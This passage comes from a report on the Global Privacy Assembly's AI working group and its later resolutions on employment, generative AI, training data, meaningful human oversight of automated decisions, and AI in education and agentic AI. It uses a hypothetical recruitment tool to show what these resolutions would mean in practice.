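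The group also did not sort its measures by risk level. It listed fifteen kinds, from continuous monitoring to research on explainable AI, but only security measures are explicitly supposed to be proportional to the risk. Many of the others repeat the declaration, including its suggestion of "independent ethics committees". An employer that had rated its tool as high risk would have to decide for itself which measures on the list to use.

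The drafters were more specific about responsibility than the declaration was. They distinguished regulators, researchers, standards organisations, producers and providers, and end users, and added a matrix suggesting who should handle which measures. The controller always keeps overall responsibility for the system's use. Developers and end users have the "primary responsibility" for assessing and reducing risks, so neither an employer nor its supplier could leave everything to the other.

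The framework briefly answers the Garante's original question. It states that collecting as much data as possible is not a "silver-bullet" against bias, and that organisations should minimise training data, use anonymised or synthetic data where they can, and check regularly whether their systems discriminate. CIPL had noted in the consultation that such checks may require data on characteristics like ethnicity, but the group did not explain how organisations could run them while also minimising data.

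The working group was firmer about explanations. It says a company should not use trade secrets, which Bitkom had wanted to protect, as a reason to withhold sufficient information. Someone subject to an automated decision should at least learn what kind of information the organisation used, why it was relevant and the likely impact. The group also says supervisory authorities should be able to inspect both the data and the models.

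The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on AI and employment* (2023) cited the framework a year later. This is evidence that the authorities themselves used the framework, but not that the organisations whose risks it was meant to reduce did.

### Employment and generative AI

The employment resolution also came out of the group's work. Members welcomed the idea in April 2021 but initially lacked volunteers. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) then led a survey with the German federal authority and the Garante between April and June 2022. Many authorities thought that AI posed the greatest risks in hiring and in monitoring staff. They disagreed about the remedy, suggesting everything from guidance for employers to bans on some uses. The same three authorities later took on the follow-up to the resolution. In July 2025 the group listed the follow-up as current work but reported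 no results.

The Assembly also adopted a resolution on generative AI in 2023, and CNIL agreed to lead a report, with Korea's support, on what members had done about it. The group had hoped for at least five more contributors but did not get them because of a "lack of resources", according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024). CNIL and Korea sent out a survey instead. The group concluded from the sixteen replies that only a few members had done specific work on generative AI.

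The working group's members had been fairly active, judging by the Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024). Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about €2,400, for failing to report a data breach, and inspected six companies that develop or use large language models. Canada's federal commissioner and three provincial authorities were investigating ChatGPT. Japan told OpenAI to disclose in Japanese why it used personal information. CNIL was giving extended support to eight public-service AI projects and three companies. Some respondents said that most of the AI complaints they received concerned facial recognition, not generative systems.

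The Assembly does not deserve credit for all of this. Japan acted in June 2023, four months before the resolution, and each authority used powers from its own law. Kenya provides better evidence of the resolution's influence, because its authority refers organisations to the resolution by name.

CNIL therefore delivered an interim report. In July 2025 the group still listed the item in its work plan, again as an interim report, for the Assembly's meeting in Seoul.

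### Work without a lead

The group's plan for 2024 and 2025 originally had four items, and the employment follow-up became the fifth. Canada led the first item, on human review of automated decisions, with help from Mexico and Italy. This work produced the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) for the Seoul meeting. Canada submitted the resolution on the group's behalf, and CNIL and the EDPS co-sponsored it.

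Two other items had no lead in October 2024 and still had none in July 2025. One was a study of members' ability to audit AI systems, including the audits they had carried out and the tools they had developed. The British, German and Kenyan authorities were willing to take part, but not to lead. The other concerned discrimination in insurance pricing and decisions, and might have led to a resolution on when insurers may use sensitive data. The gap on auditing is more serious, because the declaration asks organisations to make their systems auditable, which helps a regulator only if its staff know how to audit them.

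A lack of volunteers has delayed the group's work since at least 2021, and its successes have depended on one or two authorities doing most of the work. The group has produced several resolutions, a risk framework and a few surveys, which is a respectable output for volunteers who meet two or three times a year. These are mostly texts written by regulators for regulators, although the declaration had asked for much wider promotion.

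CNIL also works on AI as chair of the Assembly's Digital Education Working Group, which had 92 authorities and observers as active members and surveyed the Assembly about AI in schools, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *DEWG Annual Report 2025* (2025). The Assembly has since adopted a resolution on the subject, which CNIL's *AI and Education* presents as part of the education group's work. The AI working group has started contacting the Assembly's other working groups to find out where their plans overlap.

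For 2026 and 2027, the working group intended to carry over the auditing and insurance items. Hong Kong proposed adding a checklist for organisations that write internal rules on how employees may use generative AI, and was looking for partners. The members had not yet agreed on the full plan, and their 2025 report gives its end date as 2027 in one place and 2028 in another. In August 2026, the Global Privacy Assembly's official list, *Working Group Reports*, had no entries for that year. AI was again a subject at the Assembly's 2026 meeting, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026), but it is not clear whether anyone has taken the lead on auditing or insurance.

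## How have later resolutions extended the declaration?

Between 2020 and 2026, the Assembly adopted nine resolutions on AI or facial recognition. Like the declaration, they are not binding, but some answer questions the declaration left open for the employer with the recruitment tool.

The Global Privacy Assembly lists two of these resolutions for 2020, one for 2022, two for 2023 and two for 2025. The other two followed in November 2026. No resolution title from 2021 or 2024 mentions AI, although members adopted principles on neurotechnology in 2024.

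### Accountability and facial recognition

In 2020, members made principle 2 more specific with a resolution on accountability in the development and use of AI. The resolution came from the AI working group, which CNIL co-chaired, and Canada and Hong Kong led the work.

The resolution urges organisations that develop or use AI to consider a list of accountability measures. The Global Privacy Assembly recalled in 2025 that one of these is to identify a human contact for automated decisions. People should be able to raise concerns and exercise their rights through this contact, who should also be able to trigger an evaluation of the decision process and human intervention.

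A point of contact would help a rejected job applicant, because the declaration gives her rights but nobody to approach about them. A help desk that only forwarded complaints would not be enough. But the measure applies to both developers and users, so the employer and its supplier could each expect the other to provide the contact. An employer could also consider providing one and decide not to.

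Two resolutions, from 2020 and 2022, address facial recognition. The 2022 resolution followed the work of the joint subgroup, which did not include CNIL, and covers "principles and expectations" for the appropriate use of personal information in facial recognition. It is closest to the declaration's principle 1, which mentions "boundaries on certain uses" without specifying them.

### Employment and generative AI

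The British, German and Italian authorities sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) on behalf of the AI working group. CNIL was one of twelve co-sponsors.

In this resolution, members wrote that using AI to infer emotions is high risk and "should in most cases be prohibited" in employment. This is relevant to video interviews in which an employer scores facial expressions. Where an employer does have a case for using AI this way, members want safeguards such as robust testing.

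Members also made principle 5 stricter. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the resolution refers to those based "solely or primarily" on automated means. Adding "primarily" could bring in an employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the tool's score. Members added that candidates should be able to obtain a recorded, meaningful human review. They also recognised that consent is a weak legal basis where one side has power over the other, as the Latin American NGOs had argued in the consultation.

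The explanatory note describes a real case similar to the example in this report's second section. In 2018, news reports revealed that Amazon had scrapped a tool for scoring job applications after evidence of bias against women. The tool allegedly penalised applications that contained the word "women's".

The 2023 resolution on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, is harder to match with a single principle. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), members committed in the 2023 resolution to applying and enforcing data protection law in the context of generative AI. CNIL's documented role came afterwards, when it agreed to lead the report on what members had done.

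The commitment partly meets the calls for enforcement made at the Tunis roundtable. But enforcing data protection law was already the members' job, and the resolution could not give them more staff. It was probably most useful as a public statement that regulators could act on a new technology without waiting for a new law. Members repeated the point in 2025, noting that current laws apply to generative AI even while governments develop AI-specific ones.

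### Personal data for training AI

The Assembly had more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries when it met in Seoul in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). It adopted the resolution on training data on 19 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure*.

Australia's information commissioner submitted this resolution in its own name, not on behalf of the AI working group. The declaration's three authors, CNIL, the EDPS and the Garante, were among the fifteen co-sponsors. The Global Privacy Assembly does not mention the declaration in the text. The closest link is that the resolution applies the fairness and purpose limitation of principle 1 to a model's training data.

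It covers pre-training, which gives a model general abilities, usually from a very large body of data, and further training and fine-tuning, which adapt the model to particular tasks. Members agreed that data protection law applies to personal data at all three stages. They also expressed concern about "distilling" personal data from existing models without an appropriate legal basis.

A legal basis is a ground that the law recognises for using personal data, such as consent. Members insist that developers need one, but leave the choice to the "applicable data protection frameworks" in each country. A developer in the EU would therefore have to check under the GDPR whether it could rely on its legitimate interests or needed consent. Choosing a legal basis is often the hardest question for a developer, and a text for countries with different laws could hardly have settled it.

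Members are more definite about publicly available data. They say it must be collected fairly, lawfully and transparently, and that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis". Developers should also take account of people's reasonable expectations of privacy. For example, if a woman posted her career history online for recruiters to find and a software company copied it to train a scoring tool, the company would still need a legal basis and would have to consider whether she could reasonably have expected this use.

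In the resolution, members object to indiscriminate, large-scale data collection without an appropriate legal basis. The resolution does not prohibit "scraping", the automated copying of data from websites, so a developer that can show it has such a basis could still scrape.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, members require a new purpose to be compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or the law authorizes it. They add that any further use should be consistent with the person's reasonable expectations.

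Few of the employer's past applicants would have expected to help train software that judges other people, so the test of expectations counts against the employer. The employer could write to them and ask for consent, though many addresses would be out of date. It could also still argue that training is compatible with recruitment, which the resolution does not rule out. The resolution does not include the much looser test that CIPL proposed in 2019.

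Members also added data minimisation, which the declaration never names. They want developers to consider whether they can train a model without personal data and, if not, whether measures such as anonymisation would reduce the amount they need. But in the same resolution, members want datasets to be "accurate, complete and representative", so the conflict between minimising data and testing for bias remains unresolved.

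The section on individual rights has a similar gap. Members say people should be able to ask a developer to delete their data or stop using them where the law provides for it, but do not explain whether a developer that deletes someone's data must also change a model already trained on them. This matters because a trained model can retain personal data. The members evidently knew this, since they want developers to prevent attempts to extract or reconstruct such data from models.

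The United States Federal Trade Commission abstained, and the text gives no reason. The Commission also abstained on the Seoul resolution on human oversight. Its lack of support matters more than a single abstention among some 140 members usually would, because many of the largest AI developers are American.

### Meaningful human oversight

Canada prepared the oversight resolution for the AI working group, and it had thirteen co-sponsors, including CNIL but not the Garante. In it, the Global Privacy Assembly starts from the phrase "overall human control" in principle 3 of the declaration and makes it much more precise.

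Members distinguish human oversight from human review. Oversight takes place throughout the decision-making process. Review is one part of it and takes place after the decision, when the person affected can give their side. An employer that lets rejected applicants appeal therefore provides review, but not necessarily oversight of the original rejections.

The declaration left open whether a decision is fully automated when a recruiter spends ten seconds approving each rejection. In the resolution, members state that a decision counts as fully automated if it lacks "sufficient and meaningful human oversight". On that view, the rejections would still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR despite the recruiter's approval. The resolution does not bind courts, but it shows employers that many regulators read the law this way.

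Members list six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful. The last column of the table applies them to the recruitment tool.

| Consideration | What the organisation should provide | Example of a nominal check |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Freedom to act independently, without fear of repercussions | The recruiter expects trouble for overruling the tool |
| Clarity of role | Clarity about whether to assess a decision, act on a recommendation or weigh the output with other evidence | The recruiter does not know whether the score is a decision or advice |
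| Knowledge and expertise | Knowledge of the subject and training in the system's operations and limitations | The recruiter understands hiring, but not where the tool tends to fail |
| Resources | Enough time, a reasonable workload, relevant information and people to consult | The recruiter sees only a score and has ten seconds |
| Timing and effectiveness | A chance to contest the decision or limit its impact | The recruiter checks rejections after the job has gone to someone else |
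| Evaluation and accountability | Assessment of the overseer's diligence, not of the outcome | The employer marks recruiters down whenever they disagree with the tool |

Even a competent, experienced recruiter may trust a machine's decisions too much (automation bias) or give too much weight to the first piece of information she sees (anchoring). If the tool displays a score of 23 out of 100 before she opens the application, she may read everything after it as confirmation. Members therefore recommend training on both problems and testing the oversight process itself.

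One such test is "secret shopping", in which the organisation deliberately submits incorrect decisions to see whether its overseers notice. The employer could include a strong candidate with an artificially low score among the applications. If recruiters regularly approved such rejections, the employer would have good evidence that their check was nominal. This test is more practical than anything in the declaration, and a regulator could ask for the results.

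However, the resolution is weak in places because the considerations are only "some or all" of those that "may" matter, and members set no minimum time for a decision. Members also want overseers to document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's decision. These records can reveal errors by either the system or the person, but if disagreeing takes more paperwork than agreeing, a busy recruiter has another reason to agree.

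Members concede that a system may make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to check each one, and they suggest alternatives such as analysing a sample. Sampling can show that a tool is going wrong, but it does not help an applicant whose rejection was not sampled. By the members' account, her rejection could then count as fully automated, and the employer would again have to comply with any legal limits on such decisions.

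They also warn that oversight cannot repair a badly designed or fundamentally flawed system. A careful recruiter might correct some of the rejections made by a tool trained on the decisions of managers who used to favour men, but the employer should first decide whether to use the tool at all.

The third Seoul resolution listed in the EDPS's *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025) concerned digital education. Members returned to the subject a year later, focusing specifically on AI.

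### Back in Brussels

The Global Privacy Assembly held its 2026 meeting in Brussels, where members had adopted the declaration eight years earlier. Its *GPA Newsletter JUNE* (2026) listed the meeting for the week of 16 November, alongside an IAPP congress.

The resolution on AI in education is part of the work of the education group that CNIL chairs, not the AI working group. Several of the eleven principles CNIL lists for the resolution have clear counterparts in the declaration, including privacy by design and default, transparency and accountability, and the rights of individuals. The first principle, which is specific to children, is that their best interests should be a primary consideration whenever someone uses their data.

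Other principles cover roles and responsibilities, and procurement, including data processing agreements. They address the declaration's unanswered question about the "chain of actors", because a school typically buys its software from a company and has to settle by contract what the company may do with pupils' data. The remaining subjects are legal basis and purpose, risk assessments, accuracy and retention, automated decisions, and security.

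In the six commitments, the authorities promise to raise awareness, encourage members to write further guidelines, promote the resolution at home, work with international organisations and children's rights groups, emphasise the need for a legal framework, and share resources with one another. None of the commitments requires an authority to inspect a school or a supplier. By promising to emphasise the need for a legal framework, the authorities also acknowledge that guidance has limits, since only governments and parliaments can create such a framework.

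Members adopted a resolution on agentic AI at the same meeting. Agentic systems carry out tasks with some autonomy, such as reading someone's email and booking a trip. CNIL's summary gives the resolution's subject but not its terms. Canada's privacy commissioner, who chairs the Assembly, had already connected agentic AI with the work in Seoul. In a speech published in April, the commissioner predicted that meaningful human oversight would become increasingly relevant with agentic AI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

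Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations in Korea that develop or use AI, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*. They generally required a person to give final approval for payments, changes to personal data and transfers of data to outsiders. Eight were unsure how the law assigns roles and responsibility among the companies involved, and seven were concerned about how much of a user's authority an agent may exercise. These findings suggest that regulators still face the problems of human control and the chain of actors that the declaration raised, now in a setting where one request can involve several companies' software.

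### From citation to influence

Citations of the declaration are easiest to find in the Assembly's own texts. Members reaffirmed the declaration in the employment resolution and quoted it in the oversight resolution. These citations show that the authorities still regard it as part of their common position, but not that anyone outside the Assembly has acted on it.

National authorities have also drawn attention to the resolutions, as Kenya's does with the one on generative AI. Bermuda's commissioner, PrivCom, promoted both AI resolutions from Seoul and described itself as a co-sponsor of both, although the oversight resolution does not list it as one. Such references may be useful to organisations that follow them, but they are not enough to establish whether anything changed as a result.

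The relationship is harder to judge in enforcement. In December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private communications. The companies had intended to extract the data through AI agents and similar tools, according to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The regulator considered such training incompatible with the GDPR. It was also concerned about people who write to someone with an agent, unaware that software may read their messages.

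This is a substantial result, and it fits the Seoul resolution on training data, which Ireland co-sponsored. But the Irish regulator relied on the GDPR and did not mention the Assembly. It probably supported the resolution and challenged the companies because it already held this view of the law. Its threat of further regulatory action was also credible because the GDPR gives it enforcement powers, which no resolution does.

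Korea's regulator was already planning guidance on agentic AI by September 2026, two months before the Brussels resolution, so the resolution cannot have prompted it. According to CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a coordinated action on the use of AI in recruitment. This overlaps with part of the 2023 employment resolution, but a shared subject is weak evidence that the resolution led to the action.

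Authorities can also use the meetings to cooperate without a resolution. In Seoul, the German, Korean and French authorities signed a joint declaration on AI, according to BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly* (2025).

The resolutions contain evidence that lawmakers influenced the Assembly. In the oversight resolution, members noted that some AI laws already treated human oversight as necessary. The explanatory note to the employment resolution refers to the European Commission's existing proposal to classify AI for recruitment as high-risk.
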